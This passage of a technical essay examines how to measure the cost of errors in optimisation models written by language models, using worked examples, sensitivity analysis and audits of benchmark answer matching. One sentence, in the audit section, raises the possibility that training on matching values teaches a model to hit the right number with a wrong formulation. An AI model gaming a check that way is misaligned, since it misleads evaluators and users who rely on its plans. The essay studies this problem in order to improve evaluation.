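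Comparisons within a single study are more trustworthy, because the problems and coding rules stay the same. Two of these comparisons suggest that objective errors are less common than constraint errors. In the outputs labelled for *OptArgus*, objective errors are much rarer than variable or constraint errors. Among the formulation errors that SemOPT could not repair, 15 were in constraints and 4 were in objectives. The pattern does not always hold in long projects with competing goals, where Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 had high shares of objective errors.

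### Frequency and cost

All of these are counts of how often errors occur. To find out which errors do the most damage, an evaluator would also need the average decision loss for each type. If each generated model has at most one error, and every resulting plan is feasible or has a value under a recourse rule, then:

```
average loss per problem = Σ (share of problems with error type t)
                             × (average loss when t occurs)
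```

The total loss is the sum, over all error types, of each type's frequency multiplied by its average loss. Ranking the types by total loss can therefore give a different order from ranking them by frequency. In the outputs labelled for *OptArgus*, variable errors were about twelve times as common as objective errors. If the average objective error caused more than about twelve times as much loss as the average variable error, objective errors would still cause more loss in total. Such differences are possible, since leaving out the whole-number requirement in the workshop example causes no loss, while reversing the objective causes a loss of 2,600.

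*OptArgus* discusses the consequences of errors only qualitatively. It describes a reversed objective as leading to a plan that may be close to the worst possible. It also counts the "softening" of a hard constraint among the most dangerous errors in industry. A generated model softens a constraint when it replaces a rule that every plan must obey with a penalty for breaking it, which allows the solver to choose a plan that breaks the rule.

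A modeller can learn from such descriptions what to look for, but the same type of error can be harmless or serious. Suppose the generated model lets the workshop exceed its 80 finishing hours for a penalty on each extra hour. With a penalty of 25, exceeding the limit is not worthwhile, and the solver still returns 20 tables and 60 chairs. With a penalty of 10, it returns 15 tables and 70 chairs, which need 85 hours, five more than the workshop has. The damage then depends on the recourse rule.

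For each program they use to train the judging model, Zhou and colleagues calculate the relative difference between its optimal value and the reference value, but they keep only whether that difference is below one in a million. A program whose optimal value is off by 1% and one whose value is off by 90% are therefore both labelled wrong. The relative difference itself measures value error rather than decision loss.

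*OR-License* comes closest to measuring decision loss, because a hidden program checks each submitted plan against the client's rules and recalculates its objective value. The score compares this value with that of a human expert's plan that the client had accepted. A plan that matches the expert's value scores 100%, and an infeasible plan scores zero. The score differs from decision loss because the expert's plan may not be the best possible, so a system can score above 100%.

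Feasible plans from each of the eleven language models averaged between 97% and 101% of the experts' score. Most of the loss came from infeasible plans. Grok 4.6 had the highest overall score, 86.55%, which was 13.45 points below the experts'. Infeasible plans accounted for 11.61 of those points, and feasible plans that were worse than the experts' accounted for the other 1.84.

These losses look quite different from Grok 4.6's error profile, in which 69% of the errors concerned the objective or uncertainty. A wrong objective alone does not change which plans are feasible, so it cannot explain an infeasible plan. The infeasible plans may have come from the errors about uncertainty or from the less frequent categories. The published shares do not show which, because *OR-License* reports the infeasible rates separately from the error categories and warns against reading the shares as causes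 of failure. The study coded errors and scored plans for the same systems and tasks, but it does not calculate how much loss each category of error caused.

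## When does the reported optimal value show what an error costs?

The value error, which most benchmarks already check, gives the decision loss for some modelling errors but is badly misleading for others. A little algebra distinguishes the two cases.

### Splitting the loss in two

The decision loss is V(p) − V(q), the best achievable value minus the true value of the returned plan. Subtracting the reported value, W(q), and adding it back changes nothing:

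```
decision loss  =  V(p) − V(q)
               =  [V(p) − W(q)]  +  [W(q) − V(q)]
               =       gap       +  overstatement
```

The gap is the reference optimum minus the reported value. Its absolute value is the value error, so an evaluator with a reference answer can always calculate it. The overstatement is the reported value minus the true value of the plan. To calculate that, the evaluator also needs the plan and the reference objective. In a minimisation problem, the gap and the overstatement both change sign.

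If the generated model has the right objective, W and V are the same formula and the overstatement is zero. If the plan also satisfies every real constraint, the decision loss equals the gap, and the value error measures it exactly. Suppose the language model adds a rule the owner never asked for, requiring at least 30 tables. The solver returns 30 tables and 40 chairs and reports 2,400. The workshop can carry out this plan and will earn 2,400, so the value error and the decision loss are both 200.

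The sign of the gap is also informative, although the value error discards it. No feasible plan can earn more than 2,600, so if the objective is right and the reported value is higher, the plan must break a real constraint. Without the carpentry limit, for example, the solver reports 3,200 for 80 tables, and the gap is −600. The overstatement then depends on the recourse rule. If the workshop stops when the carpentry hours run out, it finishes 50 tables and earns 2,000, so the overstatement is 1,200 and the loss is 600.

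When the objective is wrong, the error in the reported optimal value no longer measures the decision loss, even if the plan is feasible. The reported value can overstate or understate the plan's true value, and that difference can either cancel the loss in the value error or add to it.

### Matching values and bad plans

The workshop can produce all four combinations of a matching or non-matching value and a harmless or costly plan:

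| | No decision loss | Decision loss of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported value is 2,600 (match) | Limit on chairs left out. Plan: 20 tables, 60 chairs | Profits read as 52 and 20. Plan: 50 tables, no chairs |
| Reported value is not 2,600 | Table profit read as 50, reported value 2,800. Plan: 20 tables, 60 chairs | Table profit read as 65, reported value 3,250. Plan: 50 tables, no chairs |

When the language model reads the table profit as 50, the gap is −200 and the overstatement is 200, so they cancel and the loss is 0. When it reads the profit as 65, the gap is −650 and the overstatement is 1,250, which leaves a loss of 600.

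Answer matching fails outright in the top right cell. With profits of 52 and 20, fifty tables appear to be worth 50 × 52 = 2,600, while the truly best plan appears to be worth only 2,240. The solver returns the fifty tables, and the generated model passes because the reported value matches the expected one. The gap is zero, so the whole loss of 600 is overstatement.

This takes an unlikely coincidence, because the table profit has to be almost exactly 52 and the chair profit has to be below 26. In the workshop, misreading only one profit could not cause it. If that profit is too high, the real best plan appears to be worth more than 2,600 because it includes that product, so the reported value is also above 2,600. If the table profit is too low, every plan that includes tables appears to be worth less than it is, and chairs alone can earn at most 2,100, so the reported value is below 2,600.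 The same applies to a chair profit that is too low, because tables alone can earn at most 2,000.

A coding error, however, can cause a large loss even when the reported value is correct. Suppose the formulation is right and the solver finds 20 tables and 60 chairs, but the program prints the number of tables for both products. The reported value is still 2,600, but the owner receives a plan for 20 tables and 20 chairs, which earns 1,400. The loss is 1,200, twice that of the misread profits. An evaluator who compares only the optimal values cannot detect this error.

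### Ties between plans

The result in the top left cell, that omitting the limit on chairs does no harm, depends on the workshop having only one best plan. Suppose a table earned 30, the same as a chair, and the language model read both profits correctly. All the best plans would then use the full 80 finishing hours and earn 2,400. In the reference model, the best plans would range from 20 tables and 60 chairs to 10 tables and 70 chairs.

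If the generated model leaves out the limit on chairs, this line of tied plans extends to no tables and 80 chairs. The solver may return any plan on the line, and reports 2,400 for each. The objective is right and the gap is zero, but the workshop may end up with ten chairs it cannot sell. If those chairs are worth nothing, the plan earns 2,100 and the loss is 300.

When the only error is a missing constraint, a matching value proves that the real best plan is still among the best plans of the generated model, but not that the solver returned it. With the real profits of 40 and 30, there is only one best plan, so the solver has to return it. Staff rosters and timetables often have many arrangements with the same cost, so a match offers much less protection. A different solver or version may choose another of the tied plans. The same generated model could then cause no loss in one run and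 a loss in the next, with the same score both times.

### Why the chosen plan tends to look too good

Errors in the objective that overvalue some plans and undervalue others don't cancel out over many problems, because a solver is more likely to choose an overvalued plan. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

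In their simplest example, three alternatives are each worth zero. The estimate of each has an independent random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks the alternative with the highest estimate gets, on average, 0.85 less than estimated. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest favours whichever one happens to be too high.

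The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because luck then has less influence on the choice. Smith and Winkler originally published figures that were too small, which they attributed to a simulation error in their correction (2007). For true values one unit apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original.

The old figures look like the result of subtracting the true value of the best alternative instead of the chosen one, since recalculating them that way gives the same numbers to within about 0.01. That subtraction gives the gap with its sign reversed, whereas the corrected figures give the overstatement. The difference between the old and corrected figures is therefore the average decision loss:

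| Distance between true values | Chance of choosing the best | Average overstatement | Average decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The reported optimal value is most overstated when all three alternatives are equally good, and in that case no choice causes a loss. The loss is small when the alternatives are nearly equal, because a wrong choice hardly matters, and also small when they are far apart, because wrong choices are rare. A result that falls short of the reported optimal value is therefore poor evidence of a bad decision.

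The same thing happens in the workshop. Suppose a language model reads the table profit as 65 half the time and as 15 the other half, so that its readings average the correct 40. If the workshop made 20 tables whatever the reading, the value would be 500 too high in one case and 500 too low in the other, and the errors would cancel. But the solver changes the plan:

| Table profit read as | Plan | Reported value | True value | Overstatement | Decision loss |
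|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 50 tables, no chairs | 3,250 | 2,000 | 1,250 | 600 |
| 15 | 10 tables, 70 chairs | 2,250 | 2,500 | −250 | 100 |
| Average | | 2,750 | 2,250 | 500 | 350 |

When the profit per table is 25 too high, the workshop makes 50 tables and the error counts fifty times, but when it is 25 too low, the workshop makes ten tables and the error counts ten times. The average reported value is 2,750, which looks fairly accurate because it is only 150 above the real optimum, but the plans earn on average 500 less than that reported value.

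A missing constraint can also raise the reported value, because removing a constraint from a maximisation problem never lowers the optimal value. If a plan that the constraint would have ruled out has a higher objective value than every allowed plan, the solver will return such a plan, as it did with 80 tables when the carpentry limit was missing.

Smith and Winkler's result is about unbiased errors, but a language model's errors may be biased. A spurious constraint can only lower the reported value or leave it unchanged, and a language model that habitually left out revenue would understate the value of its plans. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the decision-maker believed beforehand. Using it here would require knowing how often the language model misreads a number and by how much, but the error counts published so far do not include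 the size of the misreadings.

### How often a match is misleading

Most outputs with a matching value probably come from correct optimisation models, which is the best argument for using answer accuracy. Answer accuracy also catches many errors that the solver's status does not. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 338 of the 4,602 programs that ended with the status "optimal" (7.3%) returned the wrong value. Ranking by status would have wrongly put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.5, because it produced more "optimal" results (478 to 470) but fewer correct values (442 to 447).

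Several research groups have asked experts to examine outputs that passed. *OptiMind* sampled 30 matching outputs from its own system at random, across three benchmarks, and all 30 formulations were correct. This is encouraging because training had rewarded matching values, which could have taught the system to reach the right number with a wrong model. But the sample is small. If 10% of all matching outputs were wrong, a random sample of 30 would still be entirely correct about 4% of the time, so the audit cannot rule out an error rate of nearly 10%.

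In *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 359 matching outputs that DeepSeek V4 Flash produced on six benchmarks and found that four (1.1%) were not faithful to the problem.

A third audit concerns robust optimisation, in which a plan must stay feasible while uncertain numbers vary within stated ranges. This requirement amounts to infinitely many conditions, which a solver can process only after they are rewritten as a finite model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave this task to DeepSeek V4 Flash, first alone and then with AutoREM, a system that adds a short list of templates learned from earlier failures. Three experts judged the mathematics of 64 outputs from each version before looking at any code.

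Without the templates, 58 outputs matched the reference value, and three of those had the wrong mathematical structure. With the templates, 62 matched and none was structurally wrong, although one of the 62 programs had a coding error in a non-binding constraint. Only three matching outputs were structurally wrong, and if both versions had the same underlying rate of such errors, all three would still come from the version without templates about one time in nine.

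Answer matching also understated the improvement. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points under answer matching but by 11 points under the experts' judgement, because some of the first version's matches were not genuine successes.

| Audit | Matching outputs checked | Found wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OptiMind* | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues | 359 | 4 | 1.1% |
| Chen, Jin and colleagues, without templates | 58 | 3 | 5.2% |
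| Chen, Jin and colleagues, with templates | 62 | 0 | 0% |
| *OptArgus*, 13 language models | 4,788 | 580 | 12.1% |

### Why the rates differ

These percentages describe particular language models on particular problems, so none of them is a general error rate for answer matching. They depend partly on how hard the problems are. Let w be the share of generated models that are wrong and m the share of those that match the reference value anyway. If every correct model matches, then:

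```
share of matching outputs that are wrong  =  w·m / (w·m + 1 − w)
```

If one wrong model in ten reports the correct optimal value by luck, scoring models by that value is much less reliable on hard problems than on easy ones. On easy problems where 5% of generated models are wrong, only 0.5% of the models that match are wrong. On hard problems where half are wrong, the share is 9%.

The chance of a lucky match also varies between problem sets. Eight of the 64 outputs that Chen, Jin and colleagues checked without templates were wrong, and three of those eight matched. In *OptArgus*, 28% of the outputs with errors matched. For Wu and colleagues, the figure is under 1%, since 442 outputs failed the value check and only four flawed ones passed. Some of those 442 may be programs that crashed and so had no value to compare. In the tests by Li and colleagues, most unsuccessful runs ended without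 an "optimal" result.

A wrong model is more likely to match the correct optimal value when some constraints are not binding. Chen, Jin and colleagues generated their test problems at random, with as many constraints as variables, plus bounds on each variable. In one printed five-variable example, only two of the five constraints are binding at the optimum. The other three all involve "polyhedral" uncertainty, which they identify as a source of failure for the language model. An error in one of those three would leave the optimal value unchanged unless it was large enough to rule out the best plan or allow a better one.

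The chance that a wrong model gives the correct optimal value also depends on the numbers in the problem. A wrong model is unlikely to reach 29.6985, the optimal value in that example, by accident. But if the problem asks how many lorries a firm needs and the answer is 3, a wrong model could easily give 3 as well.

The experts may also have applied different standards. Wu and colleagues looked for "substantive inconsistencies" between the problem and the output, while the experts in *OptArgus* labelled errors in any of four parts of the work. A missing whole-number requirement that doesn't change the plan might count as an error in one audit and not in another.

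Errors in the reference answers also affect the rates. *OptiMind*'s sample came from the corrected benchmarks, where a wrong model is less likely to pass by matching a faulty answer. The same language model, with the same prompting, scored 40–60% on the original test sets and 70–90% on the corrected ones, so many of the earlier mismatches were caused by faults in the benchmarks.

None of these audits calculated the decision loss from the flawed outputs. An error in a non-binding constraint usually causes no loss with the current data, so the share of matching outputs with a decision loss is probably smaller than the share with a flaw. Much less is known about the failed outputs, such as the 338 with wrong values that Li and colleagues found, because any of them could have come with a good plan.

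## How much does a misread number cost?

The cost of a misread number depends on its role in the optimisation model. The furniture workshop's model has nine relevant numbers: two profits, three limits, and four figures for the hours each product takes. If a language model misreads one of them by 10% and the plan is still feasible, the decision loss is between 0 and 160. The misreading that most distorts the reported value causes no decision loss.

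### Profits in the objective

The best plan, 20 tables and 60 chairs, uses all the carpentry and finishing hours. With the same carpentry, the workshop could make one more table by giving up two chairs, which pays only if a table earns more than 60. With the same finishing hours, it could make one more chair by giving up a table, which pays only if a table earns less than 30. The plan therefore stays the same as long as the language model reads the table profit as something between 30 and 60. This interval is the coefficient's sensitivity range. Outside it, the solver moves to another corner:

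| Table profit read as | Plan | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | no tables, 70 chairs | 500 |
| between 0 and 30 | 10 tables, 70 chairs | 100 |
| between 30 and 60 | 20 tables, 60 chairs | 0 |
| above 60 | 50 tables, no chairs | 600 |

Within a row, the size of the misreading makes no difference, so 61 and 400 both cost 600. At the boundaries between rows, two corners tie for the optimum. If the language model omits the table profit, which amounts to reading it as 0, the solver may return 70 chairs with anywhere from zero to ten tables, and the loss is between 100 and 500.

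The range for the chair profit runs from 20 to 40. Above 40 the loss is 100, and below 20 it is 600. The loss from a misplaced decimal point therefore depends on which way the point moves. If the language model reads the chair profit as 300, the solver reports 21,400, more than eight times the real optimum, but the workshop loses only 100. If the model reads it as 3, the solver reports 2,000 and the workshop loses 600.

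Bucarey and colleagues prove that regret changes in such steps whenever a linear forecast supplies the costs of a linear program. The regret can take only a finite number of values, because it depends only on which plans tie for best under the forecast. They also give an example with true costs of −1 and −2 in which a forecast of −1 for both still leads to the best plan.

Each sensitivity range holds only if the other numbers are right. Readings of 55 for a table and 25 for a chair are both inside their ranges, but together they make a table appear worth more than two chairs, and the loss is 600. Readings of 80 and 60 are both outside their ranges but cause no loss, because doubling every profit doesn't change the ranking of the plans.

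### A bound on the loss

A short calculation shows that a tiny misreading of the objective cannot be ruinous, despite the jump from 0 to 600. Let c be the list of true profits, r the profits as the language model read them, p the best plan and q the plan the solver returns. The dot means multiplying each profit by its quantity and adding the results.

```
decision loss  =  c·p − c·q
               =  (c − r)·(p − q)  +  r·(p − q)
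               ≤  (c − r)·(p − q)
```

The term r·(p − q) is never positive, because q is the best plan at the misread profits and p was also available. The loss is therefore at most the sum, over all products, of the error in each product's profit times the change in its quantity.

When the language model reads the table profit as 65 instead of 40, the error is 40 − 65 = −25 and the change in tables is 20 − 50 = −30. Their product is 750, and the chairs add nothing because their profit is right. The actual loss is 600. The difference of 150 is how much more profit the generated model gives for fifty tables (3,250) than for the plan that is actually best (3,100).

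The bound is exact at the edge of the sensitivity range, where a reading of 60 gives 20 × 30 = 600. It is useless far outside the range. For example, a reading of 400 gives a bound of 10,800, which is four times the most the workshop could earn.

This bound is most informative about small errors. No feasible plan has more than 50 tables, which is 30 more than the best plan has, so overstating the table profit by 1 can cost at most 30. A slight misreading can change the plan completely only when the two plans are worth almost the same. If a table really earned 59.90 and the language model read 60.10, the workshop would make 50 tables instead of 20 tables and 60 chairs, and would lose 3.

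### Limits on resources

An error in a binding limit has no such harmless range. To see what an hour is worth, let C be the carpentry hours and F the finishing hours. The best plan uses both in full, which fixes the quantities and the profit:

```
tables  =  C − F
chairs  =  2F − C
profit  =  40(C − F) + 30(2F − C)  =  10C + 20F
```

Each extra hour of carpentry adds 10 to the optimal value and each extra hour of finishing adds 20; these are the shadow prices of the two limits. If the language model reads the 100 carpentry hours as 90, the solver returns 10 tables and 70 chairs, worth 2,500, so the decision loss and the value error are both 100.

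A shadow price holds only over a limited range. When C is 90, the formula for chairs gives 70, the most the workshop can sell. Below 90 hours, the workshop has to cut tables without making more chairs, and each further hour lost costs 20. Below 70 hours, it makes only chairs, and each hour lost costs 30. A reading of 80 costs 300. If a slipped decimal point turns 100 hours into 10, the plan is ten chairs and the loss is 2,300, while multiplying the 90 missing hours by the shadow price of 10 gives only 900. In a linear program that maximises profit, each hour removed costs at least as much as the one before, so the loss is at least the original shadow price times the number of hours removed.

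The limit of 70 chairs has a shadow price of zero because the plan is ten chairs below it. If the language model misread the limit as 60, the error would cause no loss. Each further reduction of one chair would add 10 to the loss.

All these readings are too low. Reading a binding limit too high usually makes the plan infeasible, and the decision loss then depends on the recourse rule.

### Hours per table and chair

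When a coefficient in a constraint is misread, the effect on the limit depends on the quantity produced. Suppose the language model misreads the carpentry time for a table as three hours instead of two. The solver returns 10 tables and 70 chairs, the same plan as when the limit was 90. Because the generated model includes an extra hour for each of the ten tables, ten hours of carpentry go unused. At 10 an hour, the loss is 100.

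The actual loss is smaller than the 200 you would predict by multiplying the extra hour by the 20 tables in the original plan, because the solver shifts production away from the product that appears to take more hours.

The next table compares all nine numbers by changing one in each row by 10%. Profits may be wrong in either direction, while errors in the constraints go in the direction that keeps the plan feasible. The calculations allow fractions of a table or chair.

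| Number | Read as | Value error | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on a table, 40 | 36 or 44 | 80 | 0 |
| Profit on a chair, 30 | 27 or 33 | 180 | 0 |
| Limit on chairs, 70 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Carpentry per table, 2 | 2.2 | 33 | 33 |
| Finishing per table, 1 | 1.1 | 44 | 44 |
| Carpentry per chair, 1 | 1.1 | 67 | 67 |
| Carpentry hours, 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Finishing per chair, 1 | 1.1 | 100 | 100 |
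| Finishing hours, 80 | 72 | 160 | 160 |

Eight of these nine misreadings would count as wrong under answer accuracy, including two that do no harm. The order of the misreadings is also specific to this workshop. If a table really earned 59, overstating its profit by 10% would cost 30, because the misread profit would be above the threshold of 60.

### Whole numbers

In a linear program, the loss from a binding limit grows steadily as the reading falls. Whole-number requirements remove this regularity. Suppose the workshop has 100 hours of carpentry and three orders on offer, each of which it must take whole or refuse:

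| Order | Hours | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1,500 |
| B | 40 | 1,100 |
| C | 50 | 1,150 |

Orders A and B fill the 100 hours exactly and earn 2,600. If the language model reads the limit as 99, they no longer fit, and the best remaining choice is B and C, which earn 2,250. The loss is 350, and it would be the same if the limit were only one minute short. It stays at 350 down to a limit of 90 hours, which is what B and C need. At 89 hours the solver accepts only order A, and the loss rises to 1,100.

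The owner would see little in the solver's output to suggest an error. If the workshop could take part of an order, an hour of carpentry would have a shadow price of 25, and a reading of 99 would cost 25. With whole orders, the loss is fourteen times that. A solver can calculate a shadow price for the problem with partial orders, but that price is not an upper bound on the cost of an error when orders must be whole.

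Errors in the profits are less dangerous, because the bound on the loss they cause holds even when quantities can't vary smoothly. The workshop either takes an order or refuses it, so the quantity changes by at most one. Misreading the profit on one order by 50 can therefore cost at most 50.

### Smooth problems

Many problems in pricing, energy and finance have curved objectives, so the plan shifts gradually as the error in a number grows. Suppose a firm that makes q units can sell each for 100 − q, so its profit is 100q − q². It earns the most, 2,500, by making 50 units. If a language model reads the 100 as 110, the solver returns 55 units, which earn 2,475, a loss of 25, or 1%. If the model reads it as 120, the solver returns 60 units and the loss is 100, or 4%.

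In general, an error of d moves the plan by d/2 units and causes a loss of d²/4, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The earlier bound shows why the loss grows with the square of the error. It multiplies the error by the change in the plan, which here is proportional to the error. For a reading of 110, the bound is 10 × 5 = 50, twice the actual loss of 25.

The value error makes the misreading look much worse than the loss does. With a reading of 110, the solver reports 3,025, which is too high by 525, or 21 times the loss.

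This protection covers only errors in the objective. If the firm could make only 40 units, both misreadings would cost nothing, because the plan would stay at 40. But reading the capacity as 36 would cost 96, a little more than the 80 suggested by the capacity's shadow price of 20 per unit.

### Errors of equal size in a portfolio

The best-known measurement of this kind comes from finance. In 1993 Chopra and Ziemba asked which inputs an investor most needs to get right when dividing money among shares. Their model maximises the portfolio's expected return minus a penalty for risk. Its inputs are the mean return of each share, the variance of each return (how much it fluctuates) and the covariance of each pair (how far two returns move together).

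Dupačová and Petráš (2015), in *A note on effect of errors in input parameters*, describe the experiment and extend it. Chopra and Ziemba took monthly returns from 1980 to 1989 for ten randomly chosen shares in the Dow Jones index and treated the resulting estimates as the truth. They then multiplied the means, the variances or the covariances by random errors of a chosen typical size, and solved the problem again 100 times for each combination. These are the average losses, as a share of what the best portfolio was worth to the investor:

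| Typical error | In means | In variances | In covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.54% | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 2.37% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| 15% | 5.25% | 0.56% | 0.27% |
| 20% | 8.46% | 0.97% | 0.42% |

Chopra and Ziemba concluded that errors in means do over ten times as much damage as errors in variances and over twenty times as much as errors in covariances. In the printed averages, the ratio for variances is slightly lower, between 8 and 9.5, while the ratio for covariances runs from 19 to 27. Errors in covariances matter least even though there are 45 covariances and only ten means.

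The formula that Dupačová and Petráš print for the loss compares the optimal values of two models, which would make it a value error, but the losses they report look like decision losses. When the errors in the means grow fourfold, from 5% to 20%, the reported loss grows almost sixteenfold. This fits a decision loss, which grows roughly with the square of the error near the optimum of a smooth objective. A value error would have grown only about fourfold.

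The ranking of the inputs by the loss their errors cause depends heavily on how much weight the investor puts on risk. Chopra and Ziemba used a single, low weight of 0.02. Dupačová and Petráš repeated the simulation with higher weights and found that the order changes at a weight of about 0.1. At a weight of 0.2, errors of 10% in the means cause a loss of 0.34%, while errors of the same size in the variances cause a loss of 1.86%. At a weight of 1, the loss from errors in the variances is over a hundred times the loss from errors in the means. The weight matters because the variances and covariances affect the objective only through the penalty for risk, so errors in them would cause no loss at a weight of zero.

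The importance of each input also depends on how the errors are scaled. In another version, Dupačová and Petráš made each error proportional to the spread of the values in its group instead of to the value itself. At the low weight, the means remained the most important input, but covariances now mattered about four times as much as variances. A rule such as "check the means first" therefore holds for one objective and one kind of error.

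### How language models misread numbers

In *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish modelling (choosing the right variables and constraints) from binding (putting the right number in each place). In their benchmark, the amount of data can grow while the formulation stays the same. The transport problems ask for the cheapest way to ship goods from several sources to several destinations. GPT-5-Nano solved all 50 small transport problems but only 32% of the large ones, whose descriptions were about sixteen times as long. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 100% to 90%. Across three types of problem, GPT-5-Nano's average accuracy fell from 72% to 11%.

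Long tables leave many chances for error. A transport problem with 25 sources and 25 destinations has 625 shipping costs, 25 supplies and 25 demands. If a language model copied each number correctly 99.9% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would copy all 675 correctly in about half of its attempts.

Many of these errors would be harmless. A corner solution to that problem uses at most 49 of the 625 routes. If the language model overstates the cost of an unused route, the best plan and its value stay the same. Understating a cost could send goods along the wrong route, and a wrong demand could leave a customer short.

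Gao and colleagues also classified the failures of nine language models on problems that divide limited resources among products, with all the numbers given in prose. For each language model, between 60% and 92% of failures had the right number of variables and constraints but the wrong optimal value. They count all of these as binding errors, but some are probably other mistakes, such as a missing whole-number requirement, which doesn't change the number of variables or constraints.

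The results differ on problems with less data. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* lists wrong numerical values and misused units among its error types, but neither is among the five most frequent errors of the small language model it trains. Wrong or missing variables and constraints are more common, as are missing modelling techniques.

The misreadings that Gao and colleagues describe often change the reported value only slightly. In one program with 12 variables and 13 constraints, GPT-5 put a single coefficient of 3.16 from a constraint on safety risk into one on late deliveries. The optimal value changed from 581.41 to 580.06. If the problem maximises profit and the constraint is an upper limit, the misplaced term only made the limit stricter. The plan would then be feasible, and the decision loss would be 1.35, or 0.2%.

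For Claude Opus 4.6, every binding error left the reported value within 5% of the correct one, though that covers only 16 programs. For GPT-5, 87% of binding errors did, and the median difference was 1.5%. These figures are errors in the reported value, which match the decision loss only if the objective is right and the plan is feasible, so they don't establish that the loss is at most a few per cent.

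Other misreadings are far larger. In another test, GPT-5-Nano copied the numbers from the text into a data file and then wrote a program that read the file. It sometimes recorded a required confidence of 90% as 90 instead of 0.9, which set the wrong probability for a constraint that is allowed to fail only occasionally. In a transport problem, Qwen2.5-7B copied all 42 shipping costs correctly but gave every source the same supply of 100.

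A correct number can also end up in the wrong place. *OptArgus* uses the example of a delivery firm that pays a fixed cost for each van it uses. Suppose the generated model instead charges that cost for every leg of a van's route. A van that visits n customers and returns to the depot drives n + 1 legs, so if each customer gets one visit, the total number of legs is the number of customers plus the number of vans used. With a fixed cost of 200 per van and 20 customers, the error adds 4,000 to the cost of every plan and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the decision loss is zero. If the vans have different fixed costs, the extra charge depends on which van serves each customer, and the solver may choose longer routes to give more customers to the cheaper vans.

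Irrelevant data make binding harder mainly when they resemble the data the problem needs. Liu and colleagues found little effect from unrelated columns in their first experiments. When they added similar-looking columns to tasks that require a calculated parameter, such as net profit from revenue and expenses, errors in which the code refers to something undefined rose from 36.3% to 47.6%. Such code does not run, so it cannot produce a bad plan. Liu and colleagues also describe silent errors, including forecasts copied from the wrong period and spurious constraints that rule out good plans.

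One remedy is to have the program read the numbers from a file, so the language model doesn't have to copy them. On 150 problems where binding was the main difficulty, Gao and colleagues found that this raised GPT-5-Nano's accuracy from 38% to 65% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 83% to 100%. Padding the shorter prompts with irrelevant text made no significant difference, so the gain came from avoiding the copying. These files were already correct, but when GPT-5-Nano had to prepare its own, on a different set of 100 problems, its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%.

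Correct files do not prevent unit errors either. On power transmission problems, GPT-5's single-attempt accuracy fell from 98% to 40% with the file. The most common new error was a conversion factor that made the cost of lost electricity a million times too high. If that were the only cost in the objective, every plan's cost would be multiplied by the same factor, so the best plan would not change. If the objective also included the cost of generating power, the solver would choose a plan that avoided a small loss on the lines at almost any generating cost.

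## How much does a missing or wrong constraint cost?

Unlike a misread limit, a missing constraint doesn't restrict the plan at all, but the omission can cause no loss for months. The limit of 70 chairs, for example, is slack (not binding), so a generated model without it gives the right plan until the data change enough to make the limit binding.

### When a slack constraint starts to bind

Suppose the profit on a chair rises from 30 to 45, and the workshop reruns the generated model with the new number. The best plan is now 10 tables and 70 chairs, worth 3,550. The model omits the limit on chairs, so the solver returns 80 chairs and no tables, with a calculated profit of 3,600. Ten chairs go unsold, and if they are worth nothing, the plan earns 3,150. The value error is 50, or 1.4%, while the decision loss is 400, or 11.3%.

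The loss is zero when a chair earns less than 40 and 400 when it earns more, because the workshop then gives up ten tables worth 40 each to make chairs that nobody buys. The value error grows by 10 for each unit of chair profit above 40. At a chair profit of 41, the reported value is only 0.3% too high, but the loss is 12%.

A fall in demand has a similar effect. If the workshop can sell only 50 chairs and the original profit per item is unchanged, the plan for 20 tables and 60 chairs earns 2,300, which is 200 less than 25 tables and 50 chairs would earn.

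Some constraints are safer to leave out. If each chair takes one finishing hour and the workshop has 80 finishing hours, a limit of 90 chairs has no effect. It could matter only if the workshop added more than ten finishing hours.

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write programs for 100 problems, including scheduling, routing and packing. Each program had to handle every set of data for its problem, with 4,577 sets in total. Among the programs that called a solver through Python, a checker found 837 solutions that contradicted the reference model.

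The researchers audited the problems behind 750 of these. They attributed 282 (38%) to requirements that the language model had left out, typically one or two from a long description. Another 270 (36%) came from confusion about the output format. In a kidney exchange problem, for example, all three language models marked an unmatched pair by linking it to itself, which the checker rejected. Some of the plans rejected over format may have been usable. The shares are rough because the audit assigned causes to whole problems, not to each solution.

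Omissions may be more common in practice than on textbook problems. *OPT-Engine* (2026) found that longer wording and altered objectives hardly affected accuracy, but adding even a simple constraint to a standard problem lowered accuracy substantially. The paper attributes this drop to language models' reliance on familiar formulations from their training data.

### Plans that the workshop cannot carry out

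When a plan breaks a real constraint, the loss depends on what happens next. Suppose the language model reads the 100 carpentry hours as 110. The solver returns 30 tables and 50 chairs and reports 2,700, so the value error is 100. The plan needs ten hours that the workshop doesn't have, and each of these recourse rules gives a different loss:

| What the workshop does | Profit | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|
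| Solves the corrected model again, at no cost | 2,600 | 0 |
| Pays for ten hours of overtime at 15 an hour | 2,550 | 50 |
| Cuts the tables to 25 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Cancels production | 0 | 2,600 |

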